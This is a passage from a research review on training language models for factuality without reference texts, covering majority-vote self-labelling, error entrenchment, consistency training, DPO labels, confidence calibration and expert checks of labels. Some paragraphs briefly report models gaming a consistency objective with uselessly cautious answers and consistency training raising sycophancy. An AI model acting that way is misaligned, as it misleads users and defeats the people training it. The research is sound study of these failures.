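Here *G* is the number of responses, *A<sub>j</sub>* is the advantage of response *j* under the true label, and *Ã<sub>j</sub>* is its advantage under the majority label.

Suppose five of eight responses agree on a wrong answer. If the other three are all right, the true label reverses every advantage, and the gap is 5.7. If none of the eight is right, the true label gives every response the same reward, so the true advantages are all zero and the gap is 2.8. A true label helps more when a large minority of responses are right, because it then removes a bad signal and also gives the model something to learn from.

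With the same budget, correcting the labels with the largest gaps gave the biggest improvement. Choosing labels in other ways, including at random, still ended in collapse. Since the gap can't be computed before buying the label, Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers. One predicts which majority labels are reliable enough to keep. The other estimates the gap for the remaining questions, so that the developer can buy labels for those with the largest estimated gaps and drop the rest. They report that buying labels for 20% of the data consistently improved on majority voting alone and made up much of the difference between majority voting and training on true labels.

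Factuality training could use the same approach, with a person checking a few claims where the model often gives a competing answer. The labels would no longer be strictly reference-free, but the example gives a good reason to focus limited checking on these claims. Confident errors with no competing answer would be harder to find this way.

### Why training on wrong majorities can still help

Other experiments show that training on wrong labels does not always ruin a model. He and colleagues repeated their majority-vote training on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each time. With 32 or 128 problems, performance remained stable. With 512 or more, the model always collapsed, meaning that it eventually earned high rewards for wrong answers. When they repeated the runs on the three smallest sets with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs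 always did.

They think small datasets cause narrow changes that leave the rest of the model intact. As evidence, they found that the trained model's probabilities moved about twice as far from the starting model's with 512 problems as with 32. Training on a test set of 40 competition problems, without their answers, also improved performance on those problems and on another test.

A more extreme experiment used 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, none of the majority labels was right, but the model had improved on two other sets of problems. This is good evidence that training on wrong answers can improve general performance. However, the errors on the training problems did become entrenched, as the model's answers to them became more consistent while the labels stayed wrong.

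One possible explanation is that the model learned something useful that didn't depend on the answers, such as how to format a solution. He et al. discuss earlier work that attributes early gains to formatting. They also trained the model separately on each of six problems, with mostly wrong labels, and each time its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems it had corrected when trained on them directly, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

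Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a more general explanation. Each training update combines gradients from many prompts. A prompt's gradient is the direction in which its rewards would change the model's parameters. At the batch sizes they examined, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output for its own prompt, and the main issue is whether the gradients from many wrong labels point in the same direction.

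For *B* gradients of length *s* with an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the length of their sum is

$$s\sqrt{B\left(1 + (B-1)\rho\right)}$$

Suppose a batch has 256 prompts, and the gradient from each prompt's true label has length *s*. If the average cosine between these gradients is 0.022, about what Wilson and colleagues measured on prompts where the majority answer was right, their sum has a length of 41*s*. Now suppose 64 of the prompts have wrong labels, and each adds an error of length *s*. The errors sum to a length of only 8*s* if they point in unrelated directions, but to 64*s*, more than the correct signal, if they all point the same way.

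Wilson and colleagues tested this by changing the labels on one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column compares the expected direction of the update with the direction true labels would produce. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and estimates can go slightly above 1 by chance.

| Source of rewards | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine with the true-label direction |
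|---|---|---|
| True labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True labels, flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| True labels, flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

Random label errors left the direction of the training updates unchanged, but the same number of errors did serious damage when they followed a common rule. Majority-vote errors behaved like random ones. Across five models, the average direction of updates from majority-vote labels was indistinguishable from that of updates from true labels.

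The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with majority voting. Of 134 difficult test problems, the model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66. After training, it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement came from training on other problems. Self-labelling can therefore correct some wrong majority answers as well as strengthen existing majorities.

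But 53 of the 66 wrong majorities remained, and training on true labels did better. On the full set of 500 problems, training on majority-vote labels raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 for true labels. It raised the accuracy of the majority of 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for true labels. This is roughly what one would expect if most of the gain from majority-vote labels came from sharpening and a smaller part from actual corrections.

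Wilson and colleagues expect self-labelling to fail when many prompts share a misconception, or when a model returns to the same prompts until their errors accumulate. Both are concerns for factuality training. For instance, a model that often guesses the most famous university for people it knows little about would make the same kind of error on many prompts. Their training runs were short and used one Qwen model, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

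### Avoiding collapse without correcting errors

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) examines the contrast between small and large datasets. Its mathematical model has a separate parameter for each problem and one shared parameter that shifts all the answers together. In a language model, the shared parameter might correspond to a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

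With *N* problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives a signal from all of them. If there are few problems, each settles on its own majority answer before a shared bias has time to grow. If there are many, they stay undecided for longer, and a small bias can grow until every problem gets the same answer. The number of problems at which this becomes likely is roughly

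$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

Here δ is the size of the random bias that starts the process, λ is the strength of the connection between problems, and *G* is larger when the model is less confident at the start. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial confidence of 62%, the threshold was about 536 problems. With three samples per vote, a model that starts above about 79% confidence on every problem never collapses, however many problems there are.

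This protection does not stop individual errors from becoming entrenched. In Ding's simulations, 80% of the initial majority answers were right. Without collapse, accuracy stayed near its starting level because training strengthened the wrong majorities along with the right ones. The confident models that avoided collapse did not change their answer to any problem, so their errors were completely entrenched even though their accuracy was stable.

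Ding also trained a small neural network to identify which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. A version designed to have no shared direction never collapsed, and adding a shared direction back caused collapse. This supports the proposed mechanism, but the theory predicted individual outcomes correctly in only 71% of cases and usually underestimated the risk. One confident network had almost no predicted risk, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The threshold of 536 comes from one simulation and is a poor guide to how many biographies a developer can safely use.

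### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for self-consistency much more widely. They mainly mean consistency across related questions, rather than agreement between repeated answers to one question. For example, a model's answer to a factual question should not change when the user expresses a different opinion. Comparing answers can reveal such failures without an outside text, even when checking each answer alone might miss them.

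This is a strong argument for consistency as a goal, and checking for consistency may also help find factual errors. Repeated sampling won't catch the error if a model always gives the same wrong birthplace for someone. But if the model also correctly states where the person's parents lived at the time, comparing the two answers might expose the contradiction.

A consistent set of beliefs can still be false. In one example from Pres and colleagues, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. They want the model to apply this to other questions and reject statements that contradict it. But Japan has had four emperors since Meiji, so a fully consistent model would reject true statements about all four. When a false belief conflicts with the model's other knowledge, consistency training can resolve the conflict by changing either one.

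Pres and colleagues recognise that a model can satisfy a consistency measure with useless answers, such as answers so cautious that they never contradict anything. They say self-consistency training "should not operate in isolation" and recommend combining it with other objectives or limiting how far training changes the model. They also cite work by Africa and Mani where consistency training increased sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users) in models built to study it. Their proposal is therefore compatible with the evidence on collapse and doesn't support using agreement as the only measure of truth.

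### What carries over to one round of DPO

The main methods for factuality training should be safer than this work because the developer computes the labels once, from a model that does not change during labelling, and then runs DPO. The labels can't become less accurate as training continues, so the feedback loop behind the rise and fall in maths is absent, although a second round with new samples brings it back.

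Fixed labels may also improve the model less. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen base model were nearly as accurate as majority votes from the current model, but training on them produced much less of the improvement that true labels would give. Corrections are also less likely to spread from one prompt to another when the prompts ask for facts. Learning a method on one maths problem can help a model solve another, but learning where Yo-Yo Ma was born barely helps it work out where another cellist was born.

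The published factuality labels are also less direct than a majority vote. Suppose 60% of a model's biographies of someone give a wrong birthplace and 30% give the right one, and it answers direct questions with the same frequencies. The labels treat the two versions differently:

| Label | Score for the wrong birthplace | Score for the right birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| FactTune-MC, largest group | 0.60 | 0.60 |
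| ACPO, 30 responses | Almost certainly +1 | Almost certainly +1 |
| Share of answers that match the claim | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| P(True) | Depends on the model's verdict | Depends on the model's verdict |

FactTune-MC and ACPO would not systematically favour the wrong city over the right one here, but they could still make the error more common by rewarding biographies that mention a birthplace. ACPO would favour the wrong city more directly if the right one were so rare that it often appeared in only one response. A score based on matching answers would always favour the wrong city, because the score is tied to the written claim. P(True) could correct or strengthen the error, depending on whether the model gives the right city a higher probability of being true than the wrong one.

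The effect on each claim is weaker when a response contains many claims. Suppose two biographies have 20 claims each, and a false claim scores 0.90 in one while its true counterpart scores 0.10 in the other. If the scores of the other claims vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the biography with the false claim is preferred in about 67% of such comparisons instead of all of them. At the start of DPO, when all pairs have the same weight, the net push towards the false claim is about a third as strong as it would be if single claims were compared.

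This slows sharpening but does not set a low limit on it. If one version of a response beats another in a share *q* of comparisons, the DPO loss for those pairs is lowest when the odds of the first version over the second grow by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, the odds grow about sevenfold when *q* is 55% and about a thousandfold when it is 67%. If one version always wins, the loss has no finite minimum, so the odds can keep growing as training continues. How much a single round entrenches an error therefore depends heavily on how long the developer trains. ACPO's 25 passes through the same pairs leave far more room for entrenchment than one pass would.

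Results from single rounds are mixed. ACPO's first round made Phi-3 more precise than any sampling temperature did, so it probably did more than concentrate probability on likely tokens. But training on Zhang and colleagues' semantic-equivalence labels, which are close to a majority vote, lowered the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA for Llama-2 and raised it for Llama-1. Shared errors are especially likely on questions about misconceptions, so the fall for Llama-2 could be a sign of entrenchment. However, more of Llama-2's answers were both truthful and informative, so the fall could also mean that it gave fewer noncommittal answers, which count as truthful.

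A developer could test for entrenchment directly by asking the model many questions with known answers before training and recording how often it gives each answer. After training, the developer would ask the same questions again, count how many majority answers had changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, and measure how much more often the model repeated the errors that remained. Including questions on subjects outside the training prompts would show whether the model had become more consistent only on the claims it trained on or more likely to repeat its most common answers in general.

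## What do the labels offer where no reference corpus exists?

Developers need questions with known answers to test a model for entrenched errors or to compare reference-free labels with retrieval-verified ones. But reference-free labels are most attractive where known answers are scarce. Tian and colleagues argue for FactTune-MC partly on these grounds, since in niche fields a developer may not know which documents to trust or may struggle to retrieve them.

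### What stands in the way of retrieval

A developer might be unable to use retrieval for several reasons, and how much the model knows depends on which one applies.

| Setting | Main obstacle | What the model has probably read |
|---|---|---|
| Niche subject | No clean corpus, or a search that misses scattered sources | Anything from a lot to nothing |
| Language with little reference text | No corpus in that language | Little in that language, perhaps more in others |
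| Private documents | Rules against sharing them with outside services | Nothing |
| Fast-changing facts | A corpus that goes out of date | An older version |
| Online training | The cost of searching for every claim | A great deal |

Reference-free labels are least useful for private documents, such as hospital records. The hospital can search the records on its own computers, and the confidence of a model that has never seen them can't reflect what they contain. Labels for fast-changing facts may favour outdated claims, since Davidson and colleagues found that models still accepted old versions of facts after learning new ones.

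The case for these labels is much stronger in online training, where the model generates new responses at every step and each needs a score. The corpus exists and the model has read about the subject, so the only obstacle to using the corpus is search time. Search time matters less for a single round of DPO, because the developer computes the labels only once.

The obvious alternative is to pay experts to label responses, but *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) lists expensive annotation, a shortage of experts and privacy concerns as obstacles in medicine.

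### Does confidence fall when knowledge does?

Some niche subjects lack a clean corpus but have plenty of training text. Owners of a popular old motorcycle may have written thousands of repetitive and contradictory forum posts about repairing it, even though no encyclopedia covers the subject. A model trained on those posts might have learned the subject well, and agreement among its answers would partly reflect agreement among the owners. But the history of a small village might appear on just one web page, and the model's answers about it may vary or settle on a plausible guess.

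These labels are reasonable to use on a subject with little reference text only if the model's training data covers the subject in other sources. If the training data barely covers it, the labels can at best train the model to make fewer claims, and only if the model's confidence is low.

Stated confidence does not always fall when accuracy does. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether the products that models recommended were in a shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, the share in the catalogue was lower for less popular items (28.2% for Mistral, down from 52.1%, and 40.0% for Claude, down from 50.0%), but average stated confidence barely changed.

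Token probabilities are more sensitive to rarity. *TailNLG* (2026) reports that models assign lower probabilities to text about obscure entities than to text about famous ones. But an unfamiliar name can make a true sentence improbable, so this result doesn't show that the probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

*Popular but Wrong* (2025) corrects a model's confidence using how well known the entities are. Six models had an average confidence of 0.765 in their wrong answers, and this correction cut it to about 0.25. The models' own estimates of popularity also helped, but less than outside data did. For preference pairs, the correction could help only when two responses mention different entities, since the subject of the prompt is the same for both.

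A poorly calibrated confidence score can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of widely varying popularity, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.80 for P(True) with both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, despite calibration errors of 0.31 and 0.42. Part of this performance probably comes from distinguishing famous entities from obscure ones, as with other AUROCs pooled across subjects.

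### Rare diseases

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They gave models the clinical findings from 2,000 patient records and asked for five ranked diagnoses, each with a stated confidence. The table shows how often four of the models put the right disease first, and how well their confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUROC) for ultra-rare diseases. The AUROCs use a slightly different rule for matching disease names.

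| Model | Right, less rare diseases | Right, ultra-rare diseases | AUROC, ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.5% | 1.7% | 0.571 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% | 0.777 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% | 0.905 |

The two smallest models had almost no idea which of their ultra-rare diagnoses were right. The 32-billion-parameter model ranked its diagnoses very well, but few were right. If a model is right in a share *p* of cases and a developer keeps only a share *c*, the accuracy of the kept answers can be at most

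$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

With *p* at 4.3% and *c* at 10%, even a perfect confidence score would give an accuracy of only 43%.

Preference pairs have a similar limit. Suppose a developer samples ten diagnoses per patient and 4.3% of all samples are right. At most 36% of patients will then have a right diagnosis among their ten, and fewer if the right ones are concentrated on a few patients. For the other patients, no label can favour the right disease, because no response names it. A label can still favour a response that doesn't commit to a diagnosis, which may be worthwhile in medicine.

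The choice of signal also mattered. The average token probability of the 32-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.79 on less rare diseases but 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, where it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. A developer who tested this signal only on the less rare diseases would not have discovered the problem.

Newer, larger models have more correct answers to reinforce. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first in 18.6% of cases without reasoning and 22.4% with it. A program that matches findings to curated disease profiles reached 25.6%, but its score fell to 5.2% under a stricter control for overlap between the profiles and the patient records. A field without good prose references may still have a structured database, like these profiles, to check claims against.

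### Languages with little text

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families on human translations of multiple-choice questions. The figures below are for LLaMA3 on four-option MMLU questions.

| Language | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 4.6% | 0.804 |
| Spanish | 52.0% | 18.2% | 0.717 |
| Hindi | 39.9% | 28.3% | 0.621 |
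| Swahili | 32.2% | 23.8% | 0.611 |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 8.2% | 0.580 |

In Yoruba, LLaMA3's confidence was appropriately low and fairly well calibrated, but it was hardly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

For all eight families, average AUROC was 6 to 16 points lower outside English than in English. On Belebele, a second test covering 122 languages, LLaMA3's AUROC tended to be higher for languages with a larger share of web pages (Spearman correlation 0.66). Belebele's questions are about a passage in the prompt, so the correlation may reflect the model's reading comprehension in each language more than its factual knowledge.

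For most languages other than English, probabilities from the model's later middle layers were better calibrated than those from its final layer. Zhou and colleagues used this finding to correct the model's confidence without retraining it, though choosing the layers requires some questions with known answers.

A developer could also translate each claim into English before asking the model about it, which should help if the model learned the fact from English text. But in that case English reference text may well exist, and the developer could search that instead. For local subjects covered only in the smaller language, translation can't supply facts the model never learned.

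### What researchers have tested

The main factuality studies provide little evidence about subjects without a reference corpus. Tian and colleagues chose people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages so that FActScore could check the results. Their medical experiments therefore cover a specialised field that has a reference corpus.

Several medical systems combine consistency with other evidence in training. *MedZERO* (2026) rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and for grounding its reasoning in retrieved medical evidence. The consistency reward in *MedFact-R1* (2025) instead checks whether the reasoning matches the final answer, and a separate reward checks the diagnosis.

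A radiologist with ten years of experience scored the reasoning of *Med3D-R1* (2026), a system for interpreting 3D scans, with and without a consistency reward. The average score for clinical correctness rose from 3.13 to 3.53 with the reward. This is encouraging evidence for using consistency as an extra reward, but it doesn't show that consistency could replace known diagnoses.

Image description offers a closer parallel, because no encyclopedia describes an ordinary photograph. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote three descriptions of each image. A program extracted the objects they mentioned, and the same model answered a short question about each one, such as "Is there a knife in the image?" The description with fewer "no" answers was preferred for DPO. The researchers added pairs from questions about images, using GPT-4 to extract claims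 about attributes and relations.

Before training, the researchers checked 100 of the short answers per model by hand. When LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "no", it was right 94% of the time for objects, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. Splitting 100 answers across three types of claim and two verdicts leaves about 17 per group, so the 77% figure has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

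On AMBER, a test with known image contents, training cut the share of LLaVA-v1.5's descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 36.4% to 10.3%. (One passage in the paper gives the starting rate as 29.4%.) The descriptions still mentioned 50.2% of the objects that were present, down from 51.4%, so the model did not reduce errors simply by saying less.

Results were worse for relations between objects, where accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. The trained model caught more of the false relations (86.8%, up from 60.2%), but only 54.5% of its rejections were right, down from 72.0%. The hand check had already shown a weaker signal for relations, so it looks like a useful warning.

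This is good evidence that a model can improve by checking its own long answers with short questions. It applies only partly to factual writing, because the model still has the image as input during the check, while a model asked about an obscure disease must rely on memory.

### Checking against Wikipedia once

Li and colleagues' method, KLCF, is a compromise for developers who have a corpus but find it impractical to search throughout training. It checks claims against Wikipedia once, then uses a checklist of supported facts and a truthfulness model to compute rewards.

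During training, another small model compares each response with the checklist. Let *C* be the number of checklist items the response states correctly, *X* the number it contradicts and *M* the number it leaves out. The factual rewards are

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C + X + M}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C + X}, \qquad R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(c_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of claims in the response and *s*(*c<sub>i</sub>*) is the truthfulness model's score for claim *i*, between 0 and 1. The version that Li and colleagues chose as best combines them as

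$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac{1}{4}R_{\text{precision}} + \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{truth}} + \text{terms for general quality, length and format}$$

Suppose a checklist has 11 items, which is about average. A response that gets seven right, contradicts one and omits three scores 0.64 for recall and 0.88 for precision. If its claims average 0.80 for truth, the factual part of its reward is 0.78. Leaving out an uncertain claim can still raise *R*<sub>truth</sub>, but leaving out a checklist item lowers *R*<sub>recall</sub>, so the reward favors keeping facts the model can state correctly.

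Li and colleagues compared KLCF with other training methods on Qwen2.5-14B and on a version already fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1 outputs. Intuitor rewards the model's own confidence. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1.

| Starting model | Training | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 46.8% | 0.614 | 0.685 | 0.637 |
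| Base | P(True) | 52.0% | 0.232 | 0.718 | 0.338 |
| Base | FActScore reward | 54.8% | 0.634 | 0.690 | 0.663 |
| Base | KLCF | 61.2% | 0.776 | 0.704 | 0.733 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 48.7% | 0.403 | 0.760 | 0.507 |
| Fine-tuned | Intuitor | 52.7% | 0.397 | 0.774 | 0.502 |
| Fine-tuned | FActScore reward | 57.6% | 0.406 | 0.780 | 0.504 |
| Fine-tuned | FActScore and claim-count reward | 53.9% | 0.652 | 0.757 | 0.685 |
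| Fine-tuned | KLCF | 55.7% | 0.668 | 0.783 | 0.692 |

Neither P(True) nor Intuitor rewards coverage. P(True), which scores claims without outside text, made the base model more precise but lowered its recall to the equivalent of roughly 15 supported claims per response, down from 39. Intuitor improved precision slightly and left recall almost unchanged.

KLCF did best overall, but rewarding coverage seems to explain much of its lead. When Li and colleagues added a reward for the number of claims to the FActScore reward, F1 on LongFact came within 0.007 of KLCF's. KLCF led by more on LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia articles (0.651 against 0.610), and trailed slightly on Factory, a set of difficult prompts (0.242 against 0.247).

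Li and colleagues ran these baselines only on the 14-billion-parameter model. At other sizes, they compared KLCF with the untrained model and with a prompting method in which the model checks its own draft. KLCF raised the untrained model's FActScore from 36.6% to 55.0% at 7 billion parameters and from 40.0% to 59.3% at 32 billion, so the gain isn't limited to one size.

With the reward reduced to the truthfulness score alone, the 14-billion-parameter model's FActScore reached 69.6%, but its recall on LongWiki fell from 0.661 to 0.369. With only the checklist rewards, recall rose to 0.678, but FActScore was just 48.8%.

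### How much of this survives without a corpus?

KLCF still needs a corpus, but it does not retrieve from it during training. Preparation takes about 20 hours. Each training step then takes 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 when FActScore provides the reward, so the time saved makes up for the preparation after about 78 steps.

The truthfulness model may be the easier part to replace. Li and colleagues tested it on 3,000 claims per model size, half of them true. With a few examples in its prompt, the base model classified 78% to 82% of the claims correctly. Training on claims checked against Wikipedia raised accuracy by only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points. On subjects like these, the base model is therefore nearly as accurate as the trained one, though the test excluded claims that couldn't be verified or refuted using Wikipedia.

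The checker found too little information to judge roughly 12% of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims in answers to everyday questions and 32% of its claims in answers to prompts based on Wikipedia articles. Even in a well-covered field, a developer may have to either rely on the model's confidence for these claims or ignore them.

The checklist is harder to replace, because it has to contain facts someone has verified. A developer could have experts check the sampled claims instead, but the 14-billion-parameter model's prompts produced about 693,000. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, checking them all would cost roughly $68,000 to $107,000, and specialists would charge more. A smaller checklist for the most important prompts would be more realistic.

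Li and colleagues acknowledge that treating the base model's knowledge as a boundary could reinforce its mistakes, and they rely on Wikipedia to correct some of them. Without a corpus or an expert, the method has no way to correct these mistakes.

### Testing the labels on 100 pairs

A developer without a corpus still needs some answers from experts, because unlabelled scores can't show which confidence signal is better. Jiang and colleagues prove this for two scores from a ranking system, and the argument extends to other signals. Suppose two signals vary independently, and the answers that score high on the first are right in one field, while those that score high on the second are right in another. If the scores have the same distribution in both fields, the developer can't tell from the scores alone which signal identifies the right answers in a given field.

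The simplest test is to draw 100 prompts at random from the intended subject, build one preference pair for each, and ask an expert which response has the larger share of true claims. The expert shouldn't see the labels. If the expert agrees with a share *a* of the labels on *n* pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 70 agreements out of 100, this is 0.046, and the 95% range is 1.96 standard errors on either side:

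| Labels the expert agrees with | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | 45% to 65% |
| 70 of 100 | 61% to 79% |
| 85 of 100 | 78% to 92% |

A result of 61 or more would be unlikely if the labels were no better than chance. Labels that are 70% accurate will pass this test about 98% of the time, but labels that are 60% accurate will pass only about 46% of the time. One hundred pairs are therefore enough to recognise good labels but often too few to show that weak labels are better than chance. Halving the range takes 400 pairs.

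Comparing two signals is harder. Suppose P(True) gives the right label on 70 of 100 pairs and agreement between responses gives it on 62. Only P(True) is right on 16 of the pairs, and only agreement is right on 8. The difference is eight percentage points, with a 95% range from about −1 to 17, so the developer couldn't be confident that P(True) was better.

Using several pairs on the same subject makes the result less certain than it looks. If pairs come in groups of *m* and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of pairs is

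$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 subjects, five pairs on each, and a correlation of 0.3 between pairs on the same subject, 100 pairs carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. The range for 70% agreement then widens to 57–83%. Jiang and colleagues found an even stronger effect in their rare-disease data, where 939 patients with 207 diagnoses were equivalent to about 270 to 320 independent cases. Using one pair per subject avoids the problem.

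Experts make mistakes too. If an expert is wrong on a random 10% of pairs, labels that are right 75% of the time will appear to be right only 70% of the time. Having a second expert check some of the pairs would give an idea of how large this effect is.

The expert should also mark individual claims as true or false. Counting the true claims in the preferred and rejected responses would show whether the labels penalise unusual true details, which the overall verdict can't show. Checking 200 responses at nine minutes each takes about 30 hours, and probably longer in a field where the expert has no article to consult.

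The developer needs a separate sample to estimate how often high-confidence claims are false. They could pick 100 claims at random from those with the highest confidence scores, each on a different subject, and have the expert check them. If 20 are false, the 95% range for the error rate is about 12% to 28%. If none are false, the rate could still be as high as 3%.
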